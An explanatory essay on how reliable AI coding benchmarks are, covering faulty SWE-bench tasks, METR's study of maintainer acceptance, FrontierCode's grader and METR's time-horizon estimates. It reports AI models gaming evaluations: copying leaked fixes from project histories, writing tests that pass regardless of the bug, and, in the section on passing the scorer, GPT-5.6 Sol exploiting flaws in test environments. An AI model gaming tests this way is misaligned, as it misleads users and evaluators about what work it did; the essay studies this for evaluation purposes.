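In June 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, had estimated that 5–10% of Verified's tasks were faulty, below the 16.4% that OpenAI's audit implied. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. They reached 10% by assuming the rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

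The estimates differ partly because the teams treated different numbers of tasks as suspect. The 6% figure covers only the 85 unsolved tasks. The 10% figure implies a pool of about 143 suspect tasks (50/0.35), close to OpenAI's 138. The gap between 10% and 16.4% therefore comes from the share of suspect tasks each team judged faulty, 35% against OpenAI's 59.4%.

That difference is too large to be bad luck in choosing 40 tasks, since the margin of error on Epoch's 35% is about 15 points. The selection probably matters here too. A system on a leaderboard may fail a sound task because the task is hard or because the system made one careless slip, but a task that a strong model keeps failing over 64 attempts is more likely to be faulty. OpenAI also had at least six people review each task, and more reviewers will notice more faults. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, so leniency is unlikely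 to explain the difference.

Both teams searched only among tasks that models fail, so neither figure is a fault rate for Verified as a whole. Overly strict tests turn up among those tasks, but tests that accept incorrect fixes would turn up among the tasks that models pass. The 59.4% also can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it reviewed for being troublesome. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still gives the estimate of 5–10%.

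### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) had introduced it as a harder test that would be less vulnerable to leaks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and some could take a professional engineer days. Only one of its three parts is public, and most published scores refer to that part, which has 731 tasks. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro as it had about Verified, it found fewer and milder signs that they had memorized it, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

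*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In another, the programmers had written a "not one of" condition that behaved like "one of", along with tests based on the same mistake. They later corrected the condition, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a model that follows the instructions fails. A reader who had checked the whole set replied that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

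OpenAI later audited Pro too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, notes that the best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure matches Anthropic's result for Mythos 5. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, or 27.4%. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

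OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro, on which its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% when Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But OpenAI had itself recommended the benchmark only months earlier, and the two outside audits had also found many faulty tasks. There is also little sign that the scores were misreported. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, reproduced OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 with the same scaffold.

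Some of Pro's broken tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass and doesn't lower the highest achievable score. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Tasks with other faults make up 23.3% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. A perfect programmer without inside knowledge would therefore score 76.7% or 75.3%, so the two reviews agree more closely on the ceiling than on the number of broken tasks.

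The same figures give a rough idea of how well a model does on the sound tasks. Let e be the share of tasks that are too easy to pass, d the share with other faults, and q the model's success rate on the sound tasks. If every model passes the first kind and fails the second, then

S = e + (1 − d − e)q, so q = (S − e)/(1 − d − e).

| Model | Score on Pro (%) | q, agents' review (%) | q, engineers' review (%) |
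|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the start of the eight months | 23.3 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 74 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 90 | 91 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3 | 105 | 108 |

For the weakest model, the two kinds of fault roughly cancel out. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8, the published score is about 15 to 20 points too low. No model can solve more than 100% of the sound tasks, so the last row means that Mythos 5 passed some tests it should have failed. It must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 of 180 by the engineers'. These shares are much smaller than on Verified, as one would expect if fewer of Pro's solutions had leaked. The true numbers are higher if Mythos 5 failed any sound tasks.

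According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, found Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and mentioned memorisation as a possible reason for the difference.

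### Wrong answer keys in exams

Exam-style benchmarks also have a maximum score below 100%, because some of their stored answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contained errors, including unclear wording as well as wrong answers. A model that knew everything might therefore score about 94%. Anthropic reported 92.7% for Mythos Preview on MMMLU, a multilingual version, so there may be almost nothing left for that test to measure. Errors may be more common in parts of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined. That rate may not apply to other subjects, but it makes the gap between Opus 5's 64.7% (with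 tools) and 100% hard to interpret. Each error matters more in a small test such as RiemannBench, which has only 25 mathematics problems, so a wrong answer in the key can lower a model's score by four points. Anthropic had to correct some of the benchmark's reference answers and grading when it tested Opus 5.

### When a leak corrects a faulty test

A score above the ceiling is a sign of inside knowledge or lucky guesses, but it does not prove that the score is too high. Suppose a model can add pylint's missing feature without help and also remembers `get_annotation`, the name the tests require. It should pass, because an error-free grader would have accepted its work under any name, so the leak only cancels the grader's mistake. A leak inflates the score when the model remembers a fix it could not have worked out.

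Suppose two hypothetical models can each repair 90% of unseen bugs of this kind, so the valid score V is 90% for both. The first has memorized no solutions. It solves 90% of Verified's sound tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones, and scores 75%. The second has memorized enough to also pass three-quarters of the flawed tasks, and scores 88%. Both scores are too low, and they differ by 12 points even though the models are equally capable. If the second model has also memorized the repairs for half of the sound tasks it could not otherwise solve, it scores 92%, which is slightly too high.

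In 2024, strict tests were clearly a larger problem than leaked solutions, since GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed the worst tasks. By 2026, leading models were passing most of the tests that OpenAI's reviewers thought unfair, so strict tests understated their ability only slightly, and any further help from memorized solutions inflated their scores. OpenAI argued that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

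Results on new tasks only partly support that argument. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch, so there was no earlier human repair to leak. Anthropic published these scores alongside those for Pro:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | DeepSWE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2 | 68.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
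| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 72.7 |

Opus 5 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.8 on both benchmarks. Memorized fixes cannot explain the gain on DeepSWE, so Opus 5 was better at programming, at least as measured by passing tests. Project maintainers require more than that before they merge a change.

The comparison between developers is less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was 15 points behind Fable 5 on Pro but three points ahead on DeepSWE. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the three-point lead could be chance, but the 18-point swing is harder to explain that way. The Claude models may have memorized more of Pro's fixes or been better at inferring its hidden requirements. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, and the developers may have used different scaffolds. A company choosing between these models by their Pro scores would have relied on a large gap that did not appear on DeepSWE's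 new tasks.

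## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not accept

To find out how often SWE-bench Verified's tests are too lenient, someone has to read the patches (proposed sets of code changes) that passed. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study in which it asked maintainers of the benchmark's projects whether they would merge such patches.

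### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. METR took patches for those tasks from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from, though a maintainer might recognise an old patch or a model's coding style.

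For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, with two differences. Projects normally run automatic checks on every proposed change, but METR could not keep these running on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which projects normally expect contributors to supply. This helped the models, which had not been prompted to write proper tests.

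METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which came from 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks. One might expect more such tasks, since OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about a sixth of the benchmark's tasks. But a weak model can fail an unfair test with a patch that is wrong anyway, and METR did not pick the 27 tasks at random.

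### Why the study needed human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them, so a refusal in this study is weak evidence that a patch is unfit to use. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the refusals were probably over details that another reviewer might have accepted.

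Without this baseline, METR would have counted the reviewers' strictness against the models, so it divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. This applies the correction from section 1 to the maintainers as graders, assuming they reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one.

On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 points below their automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages themselves. If S is the automated score and m the raw acceptance rate, then

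S − m = 34.9 and S − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives an S of about 58% and an m of about 23%. The adjustment raises the 23% to about 33%.

In METR's summary, roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge. By these averages, the maintainers rejected about 60% of them, and the adjustment lowers that to about 42%. The 42% figure is correct only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one in ten bad patches, the full correction would put the unfit share at 49%.

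The baseline is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 patches leaves a margin of about 13 points either side of the 68%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. With it included, the adjusted gap could be from about 16 to 30 points, so the maintainers' strictness alone is unlikely to explain it. Scores were still only about half of the automated ones when METR also counted unfinished patches that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

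The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap may reflect that person's standards more than the project's.

The gap may also have been widening. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn's tasks, the gap seemed to narrow.

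### Broken code and unwelcome code

Maintainers refuse patches for reasons that fall under different parts of the split in section 1. Some refused patches did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke something else. An error-free grader would have failed these patches, so they count as score inflation (S − V). Others worked but were long-winded or did not follow the project's conventions. The benchmark did not require tidy code, so it scored these patches correctly, and their refusal counts toward the proxy gap (V − A).

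Maintainers commonly refused patches over both functional errors and style. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. These errors probably make up a larger share of the gap that remains after adjusting for the human baseline than they do of the refusals. The human patches had all passed the tests and gone into use, so maintainers who refused one were more likely to be objecting to its style than to a failure to work. Dividing by the human baseline would therefore remove mostly refusals over style.

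Successive Claude models improved in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem, so its higher score overstated its improvement. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a working patch that maintainers rejected only for its code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

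GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but its code was much worse by the maintainers' standards. The difference is clearest in METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a person. METR made these estimates first from the test results and then from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length at 50% success, by tests (minutes) | Task length at 50% success, by maintainers (minutes) |
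|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 is close behind Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests, but only level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than a year older, when judged by the maintainers. The exact minutes are unreliable because most of the tasks are short and of similar length, and METR had to extrapolate. When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a gap of 24 percentage points can become a sixfold difference in minutes.

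### One attempt and no feedback

The models had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors had revised most of the merged patches in response to reviewers' comments. METR therefore does not present the study as a fair comparison between people and models, or as proof that models cannot write acceptable code. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. Maintainers might have rejected fewer patches over style if the prompt had described the project's conventions.

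The acceptance rate here therefore covers only first drafts. If a company's programmers review every patch, a patch refused over style may need one more round of comments, while a patch that doesn't solve the problem can do much more harm if the reviewer misses the fault. A company that wants to merge patches without reading them has to worry about both kinds of fault.

Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the 24 points cannot simply be subtracted from the scores of 2026 models. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, fast enough to close even a tenfold gap quickly. At that pace, the maintainers' figure would rise from 8 minutes to 50 in 8 to 16 months. The tests' figure would presumably rise too, so the benchmark could still overstate what maintainers would accept even as the models became much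 more useful.

METR had found a larger gap the year before in a smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), which covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), but METR reviewed some of the passing patches by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood. The common faults were too few tests, poor formatting and generally poor code.

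The tasks in the 2025 study were much harder than those in the later one. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, which left more room for faults. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, with no human patches for comparison, and failed any patch that had even one kind of fault. Some merged human patches might have failed by that standard too. The 2025 study is good evidence that a patch can pass tests without being ready to merge, but its result of zero is a poor estimate of how often models produced acceptable work. METR says the later results make it slightly less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its 2025 trial.

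### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grader

Paying maintainers to read every patch is too slow and expensive for routine testing of new models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to have maintainers write down their standards once, so that a grader could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

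The prompts are about a third as long as those of SWE-bench Pro, but they include the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. A model's failure to follow these is therefore harder to put down to poor prompting than in METR's study. The grader combines several kinds of check:

| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The change works | It runs hidden tests on the new code |
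| Nothing else breaks | It runs the project's build, formatting and other commands |
| The model's own tests are useful | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | It limits which files and how many lines may change |
| The code suits the project | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

The third check catches tests that pass whether or not the bug is there, which is a common trick or mistake. For some complex tasks, another language model first adapts the hidden tests to the patch, for instance by changing the name of a function. This would have helped with the pylint task in Verified, where the tests required a name that did not appear in the issue. However, a model that rewrites tests to fit a patch could accidentally hide a fault in the patch.

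Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, so a patch can score below 100% and still be good enough to merge.

In one task, models had to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same output. Users would see the same text as with the maintainer's version, but if someone later changed where the helper sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The grader treats this as a blocker and gives the patch zero. Nothing in the output would make SWE-bench's tests fail the patch, so the example reflects only the gap between passing tests and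 being acceptable to maintainers. A reviewer could get the fault fixed with one comment.

Each task's author checked the grader for errors by trying to pass the task with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual one to see if it would be rejected. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of false positives than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as a reduction in both false positives and false negatives compared with other leading benchmarks. Both figures are relative, so if another benchmark misjudged 20% of patches, 81% fewer errors would leave about 4%. Cognition did this analysis itself and keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

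### Scores from version 1.0 to version 2.0

At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Each set contains the smaller ones, so these scores imply about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50, if the same effort setting gave the best result on every set. The 13.4% score therefore reflects the choice of tasks as much as the model.

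By autumn, leading models scored over 50% on the 100-task set in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, replaced it with a harder benchmark and reported the same models' scores on both.

| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
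| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The models had not become worse, but more blockers lower scores even if each is as easy as before. A model that clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would clear all of ten blockers 60% of the time but all of fourteen only 49% of the time. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also finds the same bug in related code.

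In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on version 2.0 with 49.1%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The real improvement over Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June was probably larger than the 15-point difference, because the later test was harder, with different tasks and standards. More computation did not always raise the score. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below.

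The 49.1% score is an average in which patches that fail a blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so the share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page says Cognition reports this pass rate separately. The pass rate is the better estimate of how many patches maintainers would accept, though newspapers and launch tables tend to quote the score.

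Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding model, SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, Cognition published a less flattering result for SWE-2, a drop to 23.9% on version 2.0. The new scores also provide a rough check on whether SWE-2 had an unfair advantage on the old test. SWE-2, which Cognition built by training Kimi K3 further, led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If Cognition had trained SWE-2 on the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Training towards the kind of code that Cognition's graders reward could still have helped on both versions.

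Outsiders cannot check much of this. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that a leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and any requirements that the tests assume but the task does not mention. Cognition describes its methods in detail, but its tasks are private, so it is hard for others to confirm that a blocker is reasonable. Keeping the tasks private also only partly protects against contamination, because the projects are public and a model may have seen how their programmers solved the problem.

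FrontierCode may be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the original patch had overlooked. Running the original human patches through the same grader would show how much of a model's shortfall comes from the standard itself. If 68% of them passed, the same share of human patches that METR's maintainers accepted, a model with a 50% pass rate would score about 74% of the human level.

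## METR's time horizon: when the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's comparison of tests and maintainers used time horizons, the task lengths at which each model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates became very well known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people often share the chart to suggest that models may soon replace much of the office workforce.

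### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, reports that about four people typically tried each task. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

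The models then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

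METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the curve, which gives the task length for any other success rate. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, and ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, so β is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.565, and α is about 4.01.

| Success rate required | Length of task GPT-5 could do |
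|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and models usually finish several times faster. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on every attempt, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, but GPT-5 could not solve many more than two-thirds of these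 tasks, however often it tried.

### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. The tasks that determined the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also removed some flawed tasks, according to *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong. By the end of February METR was describing the new set as "nearly saturated".

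The estimates for new models became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

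Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of the five, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The shorter tasks give little information about where a strong model starts to fail, because it solves nearly all of them.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the main result is that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months. In January, Cotra had expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours,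 and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

The new tasks extend the test's range, but the human times for them are mostly estimates, because timing several professionals on a week-long task is slow and expensive. METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff judged the designs. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", but they found none of the designs good enough to use.

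METR's methods had moved far from the original chart by the time it reviewed Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Such difficult tasks can reveal a good deal about how a model works, but five are too few to fit a reliable curve.

### Why the horizon is too high for everyday work

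A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work. A company that wants GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five has to limit it to tasks of about 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is a good defence of the chart as a measure of progress, but it does not help a manager decide which tasks to delegate today.

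The people METR times are also new to the code, and METR accepts that someone who knew the project would probably be faster. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer two hours and the programmer who maintains the software 30 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an even chance of completing a task that takes the maintainer only 30 minutes. METR recommends comparing the model with a new employee or a freelancer, which largely answers the objection, because the horizon is too high only when people apply it to staff who already know the code.

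The tidiness of the tasks is harder to correct for. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result a program can check, while much paid work depends on earlier conversations and on other people. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks. They did much worse when people judged the whole result, as the maintainers did with patches that had passed the tests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Hong's tests on Epoch's own office work also suggest that models do worse on messier work.

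AI companies have begun to publish evidence from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam used data of this kind to estimate horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

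Naam inferred those long horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. Some tasks employees gave the models may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The ratios are therefore rough, but a large gap would probably remain after any reasonable correction.

The 33-fold gap is in task length, not success rate, and it affects success far more on long tasks than on short ones. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model that completes 80% of OpenAI's 16-minute tasks would complete about 99% of METR's tasks of that length. At about nine hours, the same model would complete 80% of METR's tasks and 19% of OpenAI's. METR's figures would therefore badly mislead a user who gives models a full day's work, though a user who gives them short jobs might notice little wrong.

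All three objections concern the proxy gap. They give no reason to think that METR miscounted successes on its own tasks.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Wide intervals are a different problem, because the true horizon could just as easily be above the estimate as below it. Mythos Preview's interval is entirely inside Opus 4.6's, so the intervals alone don't show which model has the longer horizon. Both models attempted the same tasks, though, and METR used the same human times for both. If those times are too long, both horizons are too long, but the error affects the comparison between the models much less than it affects either horizon.

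*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much METR's results depend on the times it assigns to humans for each task. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would not change the doubling time, because it would shift the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

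An error that grows with task length could change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for other tasks. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

METR averages only successful human attempts, which also lowers the figures. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer, and including their attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Leaving them out partly offsets the effect of timing newcomers, though nobody has measured both effects on the same tasks.

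The statistical method matters more as models approach the limit of the task set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, because METR had plenty of tasks both easier and harder than those at which these models began to fail.

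Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function of it, fitted to the data, and this predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty for AI models was almost constant across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

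The flat stretch also makes horizons within it unstable. If a model does about equally well on five-minute and 25-minute tasks, a small error in its measured success rate can move its horizon between five and 25 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so it is safer to read it as under about half an hour.

### Passing the scorer without doing the task

Some models gain credit without doing the task as intended. METR calls this cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR searches for such runs automatically, and human reviewers decide how to score the ones it finds. Cheating runs that the search misses inflate the score.

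In June 2026, METR could not give a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

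Suppose a model does 100 runs on tasks of a certain length. It completes 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 70% if the cheating runs count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 62.5% if the tester leaves them out. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, counting them as successes gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long as counting them as failures does, and leaving them out gives one 1.9 times as long.

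None of these choices gives a valid score. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Leaving the runs out assumes the model cheats equally on easy and hard tasks. To get a valid score, the tester would need to rerun those tasks in an environment where the model could not cheat or chose not to. For a user, though, a run that only appears to succeed is a failure whatever the model could have done, and it may be worse than an obvious failure because it takes longer to notice.

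### A larger budget gives a longer horizon

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, which can make the model look less capable than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the leading models' 80% horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

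The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI said in an earlier analysis that the longest task in this set was 12 hours long. AISI had also found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It was also running out of hard tasks, and the cap had partly hidden this.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. In data from AISI and METR, a task that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model that fails with a smaller budget may therefore have failed only because the test stopped too early.

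The token cap also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of eight months under the smaller cap would be five months under the larger one.

METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which partly protects its estimates from this error. It also tried replacing its usual scaffolds with the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant difference.

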